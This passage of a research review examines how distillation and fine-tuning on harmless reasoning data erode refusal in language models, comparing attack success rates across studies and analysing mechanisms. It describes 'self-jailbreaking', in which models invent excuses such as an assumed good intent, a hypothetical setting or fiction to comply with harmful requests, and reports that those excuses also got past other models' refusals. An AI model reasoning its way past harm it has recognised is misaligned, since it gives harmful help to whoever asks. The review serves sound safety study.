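Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that distillation causes "a systematic degradation of safety alignment". Their results for planted responses fit that conclusion better than their results for text added to the prompt. Distilled models tended to have higher ASRs under the stronger version of the planted-response attack, but when text was added to the prompt, two of the five pairs improved and only one clearly got worse.

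### How counting the chain of thought changes the rate

The Huawei study also measured the effect of its rule for reasoning models. The table gives ASRs for four models that can answer with or without reasoning, tested on SORRY-Bench with its jailbreaks but no added steering text. Each model uses the same weights in both modes, as DeepSeek's V3.1 does.

| Model | Answer unsafe | Chain of thought unsafe | Either unsafe | Reasoning off |
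|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 13.3% | 16.8% | 21.9% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.5% | 9.5% | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 9.3% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 6.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 9.1% | 7.6% | 12.3% | 14.9% |
| Average | 10.8% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 9.3% |

Li and colleagues report that reasoning multiplies Qwen3-32B's ASR by 3.1, which is the ratio of 21.9% to 7.0%. If only answers count, the ratio is 1.9. The increase of nearly 15 points splits as follows:

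$$21.9 - 7.0 = (13.3 - 7.0) + (21.9 - 13.3) = 6.3 + 8.6$$

More than half of the increase therefore comes from responses in which the judge flagged only the reasoning. In about 5% of cases it flagged only the answer, so reading the reasoning would not have revealed every harmful response in advance.

Across the four models, turning reasoning on raised the average rate from 9.3% to 10.8% for answers alone, and to 16.3% with the chain of thought included. GLM-4.5-Air became safer by both measures. Most of the apparent harm from reasoning in this test comes from counting the chain of thought, which the judge is known to flag too readily.

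Counting unsafe reasoning as well as unsafe answers can also reverse the jailbreak result for the 70B pair. Going by the answers alone, distillation made Llama 3.3 safer, lowering the ASR from 82.1% to 74.6%. But when Zhou and colleagues had the distilled model's reasoning judged separately, 84.7% of the chains of thought were unsafe. Under a rule like the Huawei study's, which counts unsafe reasoning, the distilled model's ASR would be at least 84.7%, and distillation would seem to have made the model slightly less safe.

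### The distilled models in Chinese

The China Unicom team that tested R1 and V3 in Chinese also tested the six distilled models in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025). They again used CHiSafetyBench, which has multiple-choice questions and risky questions that a model should decline. They compared each distilled model with an instruct model of the same size. Each cell of the table gives the instruct model's result first, then the distilled model's.

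| Pair | Correct start model? | Multiple-choice accuracy | Declined | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | 87.4% → 82.6% | 52.5% → 55.1% | 6.9% → 3.5% |
| Qwen 32B | No | 87.7% → 82.1% | 63.7% → 62.9% | 0% → 0.9% |
| Qwen 14B | No | 91.6% → 81.9% | 63.9% → 59.4% | 0% → 1.3% |
| Llama 8B | No | 69.2% → 76.5% | 60.7% → 59.4% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen 7B | No | 70.0% → 66.5% | 64.2% → 60.5% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
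| Qwen 1.5B | No | 51.5% → 54.4% | 59.0% → 59.0% | 15.8% → 7.1% |

The 70B pair is again the only one with the correct starting model. After distillation, the model was worse at identifying risky content but gave half as many harmful responses. The percentages match a set of 463 risky questions, so harmful responses fell from 32 to 16. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 50 tests. The model also declined a slightly larger share of questions, but that could easily be chance.

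Nearly all of the 70B model's loss in accuracy came from questions about discrimination, where its accuracy fell from 76.5% to 62.2%. On questions about the security requirements for particular services, its accuracy rose from 71.7% to 88.9%. A general loss of safety training would probably have lowered both.

DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 14B and 32B models did worse than Alibaba's instruct models of the same sizes. The instruct models gave no harmful responses, while the distilled ones gave six and four. The share of responses that the benchmark counts as responsible, meaning they guide the user in a positive direction, was 13 and 11 points lower for the distilled models. DeepSeek did not start from those instruct models, so these gaps show that Alibaba's chat training was better at producing careful responses in Chinese than R1's examples were.

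Across the six pairs, accuracy fell by an average of 2.2 points and the share of responsible responses by 4.9. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that distillation harms safety. But the average harm rate improved, falling by 2.5 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama 8B gained accuracy because R1's examples contain a lot of Chinese text. That explanation is plausible whichever version of Llama DeepSeek started from. It also implies that the benchmark partly measures knowledge of Chinese, not only refusal.

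### Distillation from a known instruct model

A controlled experiment avoids the problem of identifying the starting model, because researchers choose an instruct model, test it, distil into it and test it again. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports such experiments on several model families, with distillation only on harmless tasks. Distillation made the models better at the tasks but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. The paper attributes much of this increased compliance to the prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds each message. All of its experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

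Distillation can weaken refusal even when the training examples are meant to teach it. For *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. They trained three instruct models on those responses, without any chain of thought, and tested them on 3,150 other prompts. The attack success rate against o1-mini on the same test was 3.1%.

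| Student | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% |

The increases for Gemma and Qwen persisted when the team repeated the training with different random seeds, but Llama's could be due to chance. The team suspects that the more elaborate responses from the teacher, o1-mini, caused the increases. A language model classified 57% of o1-mini's responses as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" cases, which engage with a sensitive subject without giving harmful help. Removing the boundary cases from the training data reduced or reversed the increases, and the attack success rate fell for two of the models.

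This may be relevant to R1, which usually answers sensitive questions cautiously instead of refusing. If DeepSeek's distillation examples include many such answers, they could weaken a student's refusals even though each one is harmless. That is a guess, because the experiment did not use R1 as a teacher and o1-mini's responses contained no reasoning.

The subject of the training data matters too. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* compares five harmless datasets, though none contains long chains of thought. Each LoRA run used only 1,600 examples. Across seven chat models with three runs each, general instructions from the Alpaca dataset raised harmful compliance by at least 10 points in all 21 runs. Dolly, a similar dataset, did so in 18 runs, and a set of coding instructions did so in 15. Medical exam questions never did, and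 mathematics word problems did so for only one of the seven models.

On this evidence, the general instructions that make up a fifth of DeepSeek's examples may weaken refusal more than the mathematics that makes up half. DeepSeek used more than 100 times as many general examples as one of those runs did. It also appears to have trained all of the 70B model's weights, which weakens refusal more than LoRA does. In the same experiments, full fine-tuning on instruction-style data raised Llama 3.1 8B's harmful compliance from 0.7% to between 53% and 84%, at the initial learning rate DeepSeek used for the 70B model.

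A rise of seven points on AIR-Bench is surprisingly small by comparison. Llama 3.3 already refused fewer of those requests, so it had fewer refusals to lose, and DeepSeek's general examples may include some refusals. The model's larger size may also have helped. Before LoRA training on the instruction-style sets, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B complied with harmful requests about equally rarely. Afterward, Qwen3-8B complied with 23% to 34% of them and Qwen3-32B with 13% to 22%.

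## How benign reasoning training leads models to argue themselves into compliance

DeepSeek's distillation examples mixed reasoning with general tasks, so they can't show the effect of reasoning examples alone. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied nine open reasoning models, most of them trained only on harmless mathematics, science or code. These models often recognized in their chain of thought that a request was harmful, then found a reason to answer it anyway. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking because the model supplies the excuse, not the user.

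The result extends a 2023 finding by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, who showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that harmless training data can weaken the refusals of ordinary chat models. They suggested that a model may forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to be harmless.

### The models and their results

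Yong and Bach sent each model the StrongREJECT prompts as direct requests and limited the chain of thought to 500 tokens. They had GPT-5 rate the harm of the final answer from 1 to 5 and counted any rating above 1 as a success. This is a low threshold, because a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail gets a 2.

| Reasoning model | Start model listed in the paper | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
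| s1.1 (7B, 14B and 32B) | Qwen2.5-Instruct | Fine-tuning |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | Qwen | Fine-tuning |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | Llama 3.1 | Fine-tuning |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning (3.8B) | Phi-4-mini | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| rStar-Coder Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 | Unknown |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Instruct | Reinforcement learning |
| UniReason Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 | Reinforcement learning |

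The attack success rate was below 5% for the listed start models and between 60% and 95% for the reasoning models.

Some of these baselines are wrong. The two distilled R1 models started from base models, but an ASR below 5% would be very low for a base model, so Yong and Bach presumably tested the chat versions. They acknowledge that Nvidia trained the Nemotron model from a distilled R1 model, not directly from Qwen2.5-Instruct. For the two Qwen3 models, they don't specify whether the starting model was the base version or the finished one, which can already reason.

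The s1.1 models are the cleanest cases. Like their predecessor, s1, they are Qwen chat models fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning examples. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the 7B version and the Qwen model it was fine-tuned from independently, with Meta's Llama Guard as the judge.

| Test | Prompts | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | s1.1-7B |
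|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 5.4% | 62.0% |
| JailbreakBench: direct requests | 100 | 3.0% | 72.0% |
| WildJailbreak: jailbreaks | 250 | 43.2% | 51.2% |

Yong and Bach reported a higher attack success rate for s1.1-7B on StrongREJECT, 80.2%, and their low threshold for counting a response as harmful may explain the difference. Either way, training on a thousand harmless examples removed most of the starting model's ability to refuse direct requests. The starting model already complied with many jailbreaks, and the small rise in jailbreak compliance after training could be due to chance.

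### The excuses

Suppose someone asks how to read a flatmate's diary without the flatmate noticing. A model might write that this would invade the flatmate's privacy, then assume, with no basis in the request, that the flatmate has agreed to it as part of a game, and go on to help.

Yong and Bach hand-sorted 100 such chains of thought from five models into six types. The model may assume that the user means well, that the situation is hypothetical, or that the answer is for education or fiction, or it may think of good consequences or possible legal exceptions. Good intentions, hypothetical situations and good consequences were among the most common. They found none of the usual phrases for these excuses, such as "maybe the user", in s1.1's training data, so the model did not simply copy them from there.

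GPT-5 identified the sentences that contained excuses. Yong and Bach checked its labels against their own on 250 chains of thought, which contained nearly 8,300 sentences. GPT-5 flagged 93% of the chains that contained an excuse, and 94% of the chains it flagged did contain one.

Depending on the model, 20% to 60% of the harmful answers followed a chain of thought with a flagged excuse. So at least 40% of each model's harmful answers had no flagged excuse, and Yong and Bach accept that other mechanisms may account for these.

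The evidence that the models still recognize harmful requests is weaker than it looks. In more than 85% of the chains with an excuse, the model had also identified the request as harmful or illegal. But GPT-5's instructions defined an excuse as something a model offers when it clearly understands the harm, which partly guarantees this result. When asked directly, the models classified 95% to 99% of the StrongREJECT requests as unsafe, but all of those requests are harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would score 100%.

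### Measuring compliance and perceived harm

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Yong and Bach looked for one direction in these numbers that tracks compliance and another that tracks the model's estimate of how harmful a request is.

To find the compliance direction, they gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 100 questions from XSTest under opposite system prompts, one telling it always to help and the other always to decline. They wrote five such pairs of prompts and kept only the responses that followed the instruction. For each layer $l$, they averaged the activations $h_l$ over the tokens of the responses and took the difference:

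$$v_l = \text{mean}(h_l \mid \text{helps}) - \text{mean}(h_l \mid \text{declines})$$

For perceived harm, they asked the model to classify requests as safe or unsafe, using system prompts that dictated the answer. The two directions were nearly independent, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction.

They could then score any point in a chain of thought by how far its activation lies along a direction:

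$$\text{score}_l = \frac{\langle h_l, v_l \rangle}{\lVert V \rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. $V$ joins the directions from all the layers, and dividing by its length makes the layers comparable. With one layer, a direction of (3, 4) and an activation of (1, 2), the score is (3 + 8)/5 = 2.2.

At the end of a harmful request, before any reasoning, the compliance score was strongly negative for the Qwen starting model and strongly positive for s1.1-7B. This gap appeared in the later layers. The scores changed again during reasoning. In one detailed example, the request was for help with a hateful website. s1.1-7B first wrote that such sites are often illegal. As it then wrote that the user might be curious or a student, the perceived harm score fell and the compliance score rose.

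The scores are less informative about a request's perceived harm before s1.1-7B starts reasoning. StrongREJECT requests scored as safe when Yong and Bach calculated the harm direction from response tokens, but as unsafe when they calculated it from prompt tokens. In the detailed example, perceived harm fell where the model made excuses with both methods.

### Correlation and causation

The scores by themselves show only that certain activations accompany certain text. Three further experiments test for cause and effect.

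In the first experiment, Yong and Bach replaced the excuses. When GPT-5 flagged a sentence, they paused the model and had it regenerate the sentence until GPT-5 no longer flagged it. Over 102 hand-labelled cases, the original excuses raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harm by 2.9. The replacements changed these scores by −0.2 and +0.1, respectively. Since the preceding text was the same, the excuse must have caused the shift. But the experiment didn't measure whether the model went on to refuse. A sentence about a story may also move the activations toward "harmless" because of its subject, without affecting what the model decides.

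The second experiment changed the activations directly. Right after an excuse, Yong and Bach added a multiple of the harm direction to every layer:

$$h_l \leftarrow h_l + \alpha v_l$$

Without this steering, about 90% of the answers received a 3, meaning an accurate outline with some specific details. The model refused more often as $\alpha$ increased. Subtracting the compliance direction also produced refusals. The directions can therefore control the answer, but this doesn't prove that the earlier fall in perceived harm made the model comply. A strong enough push toward "harmful" might produce a refusal after any chain of thought. Steering along a random direction, or in chains without an excuse, would help rule this out.

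In the third, they sent other models harmful requests with s1.1-7B's excuses attached. The excuses got past the refusals of the Qwen start model and of chat models from other families. This is good evidence that the wording can produce compliance without reasoning training. It is less clear that the wording works the same way in a chain of thought, because a model may give more weight to an excuse that appears to come from the user.

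### Fifty safety examples

Yong and Bach also tried to prevent the problem with examples from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 harmful requests, each paired with reasoning that refers to a written policy and ends in a refusal. They mixed 50 of these examples into s1.1-7B's training data and retrained it, starting again from the same Qwen model. They did the same with a Llama 3 8B model.

| ASR | s1.1-7B | With 50 safety examples | Llama 8B, reasoning only | With 50 safety examples |
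|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 80.2% | 4.9% | 81.7% | 8.1% |
| The same, reworded in the past tense | 88.6% | 16.8% | 89.4% | 17.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 19.7% | 94.1% | 24.6% |

The retrained Qwen model kept its scores on science and mathematics tests. Yong and Bach did not report how often the model refused harmless requests, so the low attack success rates may partly reflect over-refusal.

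About 37% of the retrained model's safe responses still contained an excuse in the chain of thought, but the model refused anyway, so an excuse alone is not enough to produce a harmful answer. Excuses seem to lead to harmful answers mainly in models that reasoning training has already made more compliant. The retrained model had a lower compliance score than s1.1-7B, whose score was high before it generated any text.

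### Forgetting

Yong and Bach argue that self-jailbreaking differs from forgetting because the models still recognize harm. Recent work weakens this argument by showing that ordinary chat models can also stop refusing harmful requests while still recognizing the harm.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* shows where fine-tuning can weaken a model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests. It applies a classifier, trained before fine-tuning, at the last token of the request and at the last token before the answer. At the end of the request, the classifier separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly in every fine-tuned model. Just before the answer, the models whose refusals had weakened retained a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the others.

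The requests that the models complied with had moved furthest toward the harmless average. On a scale where the average harmless request is 0 and the average harmful one was originally 1, their median just before the answer was 0.39, compared with 0.62 for requests the models still refused. This is only a correlation, because the experiments did not intervene on the activations. Although the fine-tuned models answered without reasoning first, the pattern resembles s1.1-7B's high compliance score at the end of the request.

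Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a similar account in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples, which raised the ASR from near zero to as much as 85.7%. They converted the activations at each layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. After fine-tuning, refusal words still became more likely in the later layers, but compliance words rose earlier and further. Starting the response with a fixed refusal phrase halved the ASR without retraining.

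They also swapped activations between the models before and after fine-tuning and found that the final layer most influenced whether the model refused. This experiment provides causal evidence, but the result is unsurprising because the final layer's activation directly determines the next token.

Both studies suggest that harmless fine-tuning weakens the link between recognizing harm and refusing. If so, a reasoning model could lose refusal in the same way, and its excuses might be a result of that loss. But ordinary fine-tuning does not fully explain why s1.1 refuses less. Training on mathematics problems with short solutions rarely weakened refusal in the chat-model experiments, whereas training s1.1 on 1,000 long chains of thought removed most of it. The long reasoning may explain the difference, or s1.1's training may have changed the model more than the LoRA training in those experiments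 did.

Quick repairs also seem to show that the models haven't forgotten what is harmful, because ten examples are too few to reteach all of it. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-7B on ten STAR-1 examples and cut its attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 62.0% to 1.9%. However, the share of harmless XSTest prompts it answered fell from 100% to 30.2%. The model may have learned to refuse anything that looked risky, which requires less knowledge than telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

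### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, locate the failure at the end of the reasoning. They trained a classifier to predict refusal from activations and applied it to every token of the chain of thought. In poorly aligned models, including distilled versions of R1, the predicted chance of refusal rose and stayed high for most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning. Better-aligned reasoning models showed little or no drop.

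To find the cause, Yin and colleagues measured how much each attention head, a part of the network that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, contributed to the drop. A small number of heads strongly suppressed refusal. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%, which is causal evidence that those heads affect refusal. They warn that each head may serve several purposes and that a network can partly compensate for the loss of one.

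The high score during the reasoning is harder to interpret. The classifier was trained on refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, so it may detect a harmful subject rather than an intention to refuse. If so, the high score shows only that the model still recognizes the subject as harmful, as it does in the other studies.

The cliff also seems to conflict with Yong and Bach's account, in which perceived harm falls at each excuse during the reasoning. Both studies include the distilled Qwen 7B and Llama 8B models, but Yong and Bach took their internal measurements mainly from s1.1-7B. Yin and colleagues' averaging over many chains of different lengths could also hide short drops at individual sentences.

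Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, found that activations for harmful and harmless requests differed more at the start of the final answer than at the start of the reasoning in two distilled R1 models and gpt-oss-20b. This result is compatible with a cliff, though it looks like the opposite, because a larger difference does not have to favour refusal. This evidence is also correlational.

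### The first sentence

The outcome may instead be settled before the model offers any excuse. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* describes an experiment that cut off chains of thought after each sentence and had the model complete each truncated chain ten times. It used 32 requests for which the outcome varied between chains but was nearly fixed for any given chain. The outcome often became predictable after the first sentence for the distilled Llama 8B model, and more gradually for gpt-oss-20b.

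Openings with almost the same meaning led to opposite results. In one example, the model nearly always refused when its chain of thought began by describing the request as someone else's question, but usually complied when it began by treating the request as its own problem to solve. The same openings had broadly similar effects on the distilled Qwen 7B model, perhaps because both models learned them from R1.

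The experiment fixed the opening and let the rest vary, so it provides causal evidence about the text. But the requests were selected, and the opening may make no difference for many others. In Yong and Bach's detailed example, which fits the pattern, s1.1-7B began by treating the hateful website as its own task. Its later excuses may have helped cause the harmful answer, or the first sentence may already have determined it.

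### Telling the explanations apart

These mechanisms can operate together, but they predict different results if researchers intervene on the reasoning.

| Explanation | Where the failure begins | If the model skips its reasoning | If an excuse is replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | At the excuses | It refuses much more often | It refuses more often |
| Forgetting what is harmful | At the request | It still complies | It still complies |
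| A weaker link from recognition to refusal | Just before the model starts writing | It still complies | Little changes |
| Refusal cliff | At the end of the reasoning | It refuses more often | Little changes |
| First sentence | At the opening | It may refuse more often | Little changes |

Evidence on whether skipping the reasoning makes models safer is mixed. Yin and colleagues found that cutting reasoning short made the cliff smaller and refusals more common. Yong and Bach cite an earlier study by Jiang and colleagues that found preventing reasoning made models substantially safer. But Latif and colleagues found only small effects when they switched reasoning on and off in four Qwen3 models. Judged by final answers, reasoning raised the unsafe rate from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7B model. In the 8B model, it rose only from 18.3% to 20.0%, which could be chance. Most of the unsafe answers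 in those models didn't depend on reasoning first.

The most useful experiment would compare s1.1-7B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, because s1.1-7B is known to have been trained from that model and refuses far less often. Researchers could replace each excuse in the reasoning, let the model finish, and count refusals instead of measuring activations. They could also swap chains of thought between the two models. If the Qwen model complied after reading s1.1-7B's reasoning, and s1.1-7B refused after reading Qwen's, the reasoning text would be the main influence on whether a model complies. If each model kept to its usual behaviour, the changed weights would be the main cause.

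## Reinforcement learning against fine-tuning from the same start model

Fine-tuning on a thousand harmless examples removed most of s1.1-7B's refusals. Many reasoning models, including R1, also get their ability from reinforcement learning, and a fair comparison of the two methods needs models trained from the same chat model. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, by Cho, Song and colleagues at Duke University and Amazon, makes such a comparison. It concludes that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) damages safety and that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not. Its evidence about SFT is much stronger than its evidence about RLVR.

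### Three models from one chat model

Three of the models started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's chat model. Cho and colleagues trained one with RLVR on mathematics. Other groups had made the other two, s1.1-32B and OpenThinker-32B, by SFT on reasoning traces. s1.1-32B is a larger version of the model that Yong and Bach studied, and OpenThinker-32B was trained on about 114,000 examples.

Each model answered 1,418 harmful prompts from five existing sets. HarmBench's automatic judge classified each response as harmful or not, and a smaller network trained to predict harm scored it from 0 to 4. For every prompt, Cho and colleagues subtracted the start model's result from the trained model's, then averaged the differences. This pairing prevents unusually provocative prompts from counting against only one model.

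The table gives the share of responses that HarmBench's judge marked as harmful. The bottom row weights each set by its number of prompts.

| Prompt set | Prompts | Start model | RLVR | OpenThinker | s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-BeaverTails: many kinds of harm | 1,000 | 9.9% | 15.7% | 27.5% | 50.3% |
| I-CoNa: hate speech | 178 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 20.2% |
| I-PhysicalSafety: physical danger | 100 | 16.0% | 14.0% | 35.0% | 29.0% |
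| Q-Harm: harmful questions | 100 | 10.0% | 12.0% | 33.0% | 45.0% |
| I-Controversial: divisive topics | 40 | 5.0% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 30.0% |
| All | 1,418 | 9.8% | 13.8% | 25.0% | 44.1% |

Both judges found that SFT had a large effect. Averaged over the two models, SFT raised the harmful rate by 24.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.7 to 26.7) and the average harm score by 0.83 (interval 0.78 to 0.87).

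Harmfulness did not increase with the number of training examples. s1.1 was trained on far fewer examples than OpenThinker but became much more harmful. It also got worse on every prompt set, whereas OpenThinker was no worse than the start model on hate speech and divisive topics.

The RLVR model was far safer than either, but less safe than its start model. On the largest set, its harmful rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 10,000 tests. The other judge's average score on the same set also rose, from 1.09 to 1.35. The changes on the four smaller sets were small and went in both directions.

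### An average over different start models

Cho and colleagues nevertheless report that RLVR lowered the harmful rate by 3.2 points (interval 2.3 to 4.1). It had almost no effect on the harm score, which fell by 0.02 (interval from a fall of 0.04 to a rise of about 0.01). These figures are averages over six RLVR models, only three of which started as chat models.

The next table gives each model's harmful rate before and after training, again weighted by the number of prompts.

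| Start model | Kind | RLVR training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Chat | Mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Chat | Mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Chat | Code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | Mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base | Mathematics | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base | Mathematics, with a different algorithm | 59.8% | 39.4% |

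The average fall in the harmful-response rate comes entirely from the two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful responses to most prompts before any RLVR. The other four all got slightly worse. For the three that began as chat models, the rate rose by an average of 2.3 points, about a tenth of the rise after SFT. The second judge also scored the 32B model as less safe than its start model, but it scored the model trained on code as clearly safer, so the evidence on the 7B chat models is mixed.

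The significance test does not settle the matter either. Cho and colleagues tested whether harm had risen on average across all six models and found no sign that it had, but such a test cannot detect a rise in some models if others fall by more. The interval is narrow because it is based on more than 8,000 pairs of responses, but those came from only six training runs, whose effects ranged from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 4. The effect of a seventh run could easily be outside the interval.

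Another doubt is that Cho and colleagues give two start models for the model with the largest fall, Qwen2.5-Math-7B in one table and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in another. The first is probably right. The model solved 66.2% of a set of school mathematics problems, almost the same as Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 65.6% and far below Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 91.4%, and the published average can be reproduced only if the model started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If it had started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RLVR would have raised its harmful rate from 14.5% to 39.4%, as much as SFT did on average.

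### How much each model learned

A training run that barely changes a model will also barely change its refusals, which may be the main reason the 32B RLVR model's refusals changed so little.

| Mathematics test | Start model | RLVR | OpenThinker | s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 81.6% | 82.2% | 93.2% | 91.6% |
| AIME 2024 (contest problems) | 13.3% | 16.7% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

The contest has 30 problems, so RLVR gained the model one correct answer. SFT gained OpenThinker 14 and s1.1 12. R1-Zero's much longer run of reinforcement learning raised its score on the same contest by more than 60 points. Cho and colleagues used small public sets of mathematics problems and stopped training early. (Their main text names GSM8K, a set of school problems, as the training data, and their appendix names MATH, a harder set.)

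RLVR produced large gains in two of the 7B models, raising their MATH500 scores from about 64% to about 79%. Both started from base models, which had little refusal behavior to lose. None of the models with published mathematics scores both started as a chat model and learned a great deal of reasoning through RLVR, which is the combination that matters for the claim that RLVR is safe.

The test may also have favoured RLVR in two ways. First, every prompt used the same bare template, with no system prompt and a stock phrase asking for step-by-step reasoning. Cho and colleagues had used this template for their own RLVR training, while the developers of the SFT models presumably used others. Changing the template for the 32B RLVR model changed its harm scores. Second, Cho and colleagues do not say whether the judges saw the chain of thought, which is much longer in models such as s1.1 and gives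 a judge more to object to. Neither problem is likely to explain the whole gap, since Yong and Bach found a large loss of refusal in s1.1-7B when GPT-5 judged only the final answers.

### The theory

Cho and colleagues also argue mathematically that RLVR should preserve safety. They model a response as a choice among paths, where a path is a general way of responding to a prompt. Each path $r$ has a fixed chance of success, $g(r)$, and a fixed chance of being safe, $s(r)$. The start model takes path $r$ with probability $p(r)$, and training changes this to $q(r)$.

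RLVR usually includes a penalty for drifting from the start model. Training then looks for the $q$ that makes the following as large as possible:

$$\sum_r q(r)\,g(r) \;-\; \beta \sum_r q(r)\log\frac{q(r)}{p(r)}$$

The first sum is the average success rate. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones and is zero when they are the same. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty for this divergence.

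At the best $q$, moving a tiny amount of probability from one path to another must bring no gain, or training could still improve. Adding a little probability to path $r$ gains $g(r)$ and costs $\beta\log\frac{q(r)}{p(r)}$, plus an amount that is the same for every path. The gain minus the cost must therefore be equal for all paths, and that is only possible if

$$q(r) = \frac{p(r)\,w(r)}{\text{E}[w]}, \qquad w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$$

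RLVR multiplies the probability of each path by a weight that grows with its success, then divides by the average weight, $\text{E}[w]$, so the probabilities add up to 1. All averages here use the start model's probabilities.

The trained model's safety is the average of $s$ under the new probabilities, which is $\text{E}[sw]/\text{E}[w]$. Subtracting the start model's safety, $\text{E}[s]$, gives

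$$\text{change in safety} = \frac{\text{E}[sw]}{\text{E}[w]} - \text{E}[s] = \frac{\text{Cov}(s,w)}{\text{E}[w]}$$

The covariance is positive if more successful paths tend to be safer, negative if they tend to be less safe, and zero if safety is unrelated to success.

Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the start model takes two paths equally often. The first always succeeds and is safe 60% of the time. The second never succeeds and is safe 90% of the time. The start model is safe 75% of the time. The weights are $e^1 = 2.72$ and $e^0 = 1$, so the trained model takes the first path 73% of the time, and its safety is

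$$0.73 \times 0.60 + 0.27 \times 0.90 \approx 0.68$$

The formula gives the same answer. Dividing the covariance (−0.129) by the mean weight (1.86) gives a fall of about 7 points. If both paths were safe 75% of the time, the covariance would be zero and safety would stay at 75%, however strongly training favoured the first path.

The penalty protects safety in this example only because $\beta$ is large. Cho and colleagues used values from 0.0001 to 0.001 in their runs. At 0.001, the first path's weight is $e^{1000}$, so the best policy takes that path almost every time and safety falls to 60%. Their worst-case bound limits the change in safety to 46 points in the example with $\beta = 1$, where the true change is 7. At values as small as those in their runs, the bound is 100 points, the largest change possible.

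### Where the theorem stops

The larger difficulty is that the theorem covers only the prompts the model trains on. RLVR rewards the model on mathematics problems, where nearly every response is harmless. Safety therefore hardly varies between paths, and the covariance is close to zero. The theorem correctly predicts that the model's answers to mathematics problems will remain safe, which was not in doubt.

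Harmful requests never appear in the training, so neither the reward nor the penalty applies to them, and the objective is the same whether the model refuses them or complies with all of them. Cho and colleagues argue that if the reward is zero outside the target task, success and safety are independent and safety cannot change. This would follow if training could adjust the model's behaviour on each prompt separately. But a network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that improves its algebra can also change how it responds to a request for help with fraud.

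The argument would also imply that SFT on mathematics leaves refusal unchanged, since that training doesn't include harmful requests either, but s1.1 shows that refusal does change. The theorem doesn't explain why changes learned on harmless problems spread to harmful requests more after SFT than after RLVR, because it has no term for that spread.

### Learning from the model's own text

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) give a better-tested explanation in *Retaining by Doing*. They compared the two methods from the same four chat models, training each model on one of three tasks (following detailed instructions, general knowledge questions and arithmetic puzzles) and then measuring how much performance it lost on other tasks. For SFT, the example responses came from a larger Llama model. The table gives their results for the two larger models, in percentage points. A negative loss is an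 improvement.

| Start model | Training task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | RLVR gain | RLVR loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
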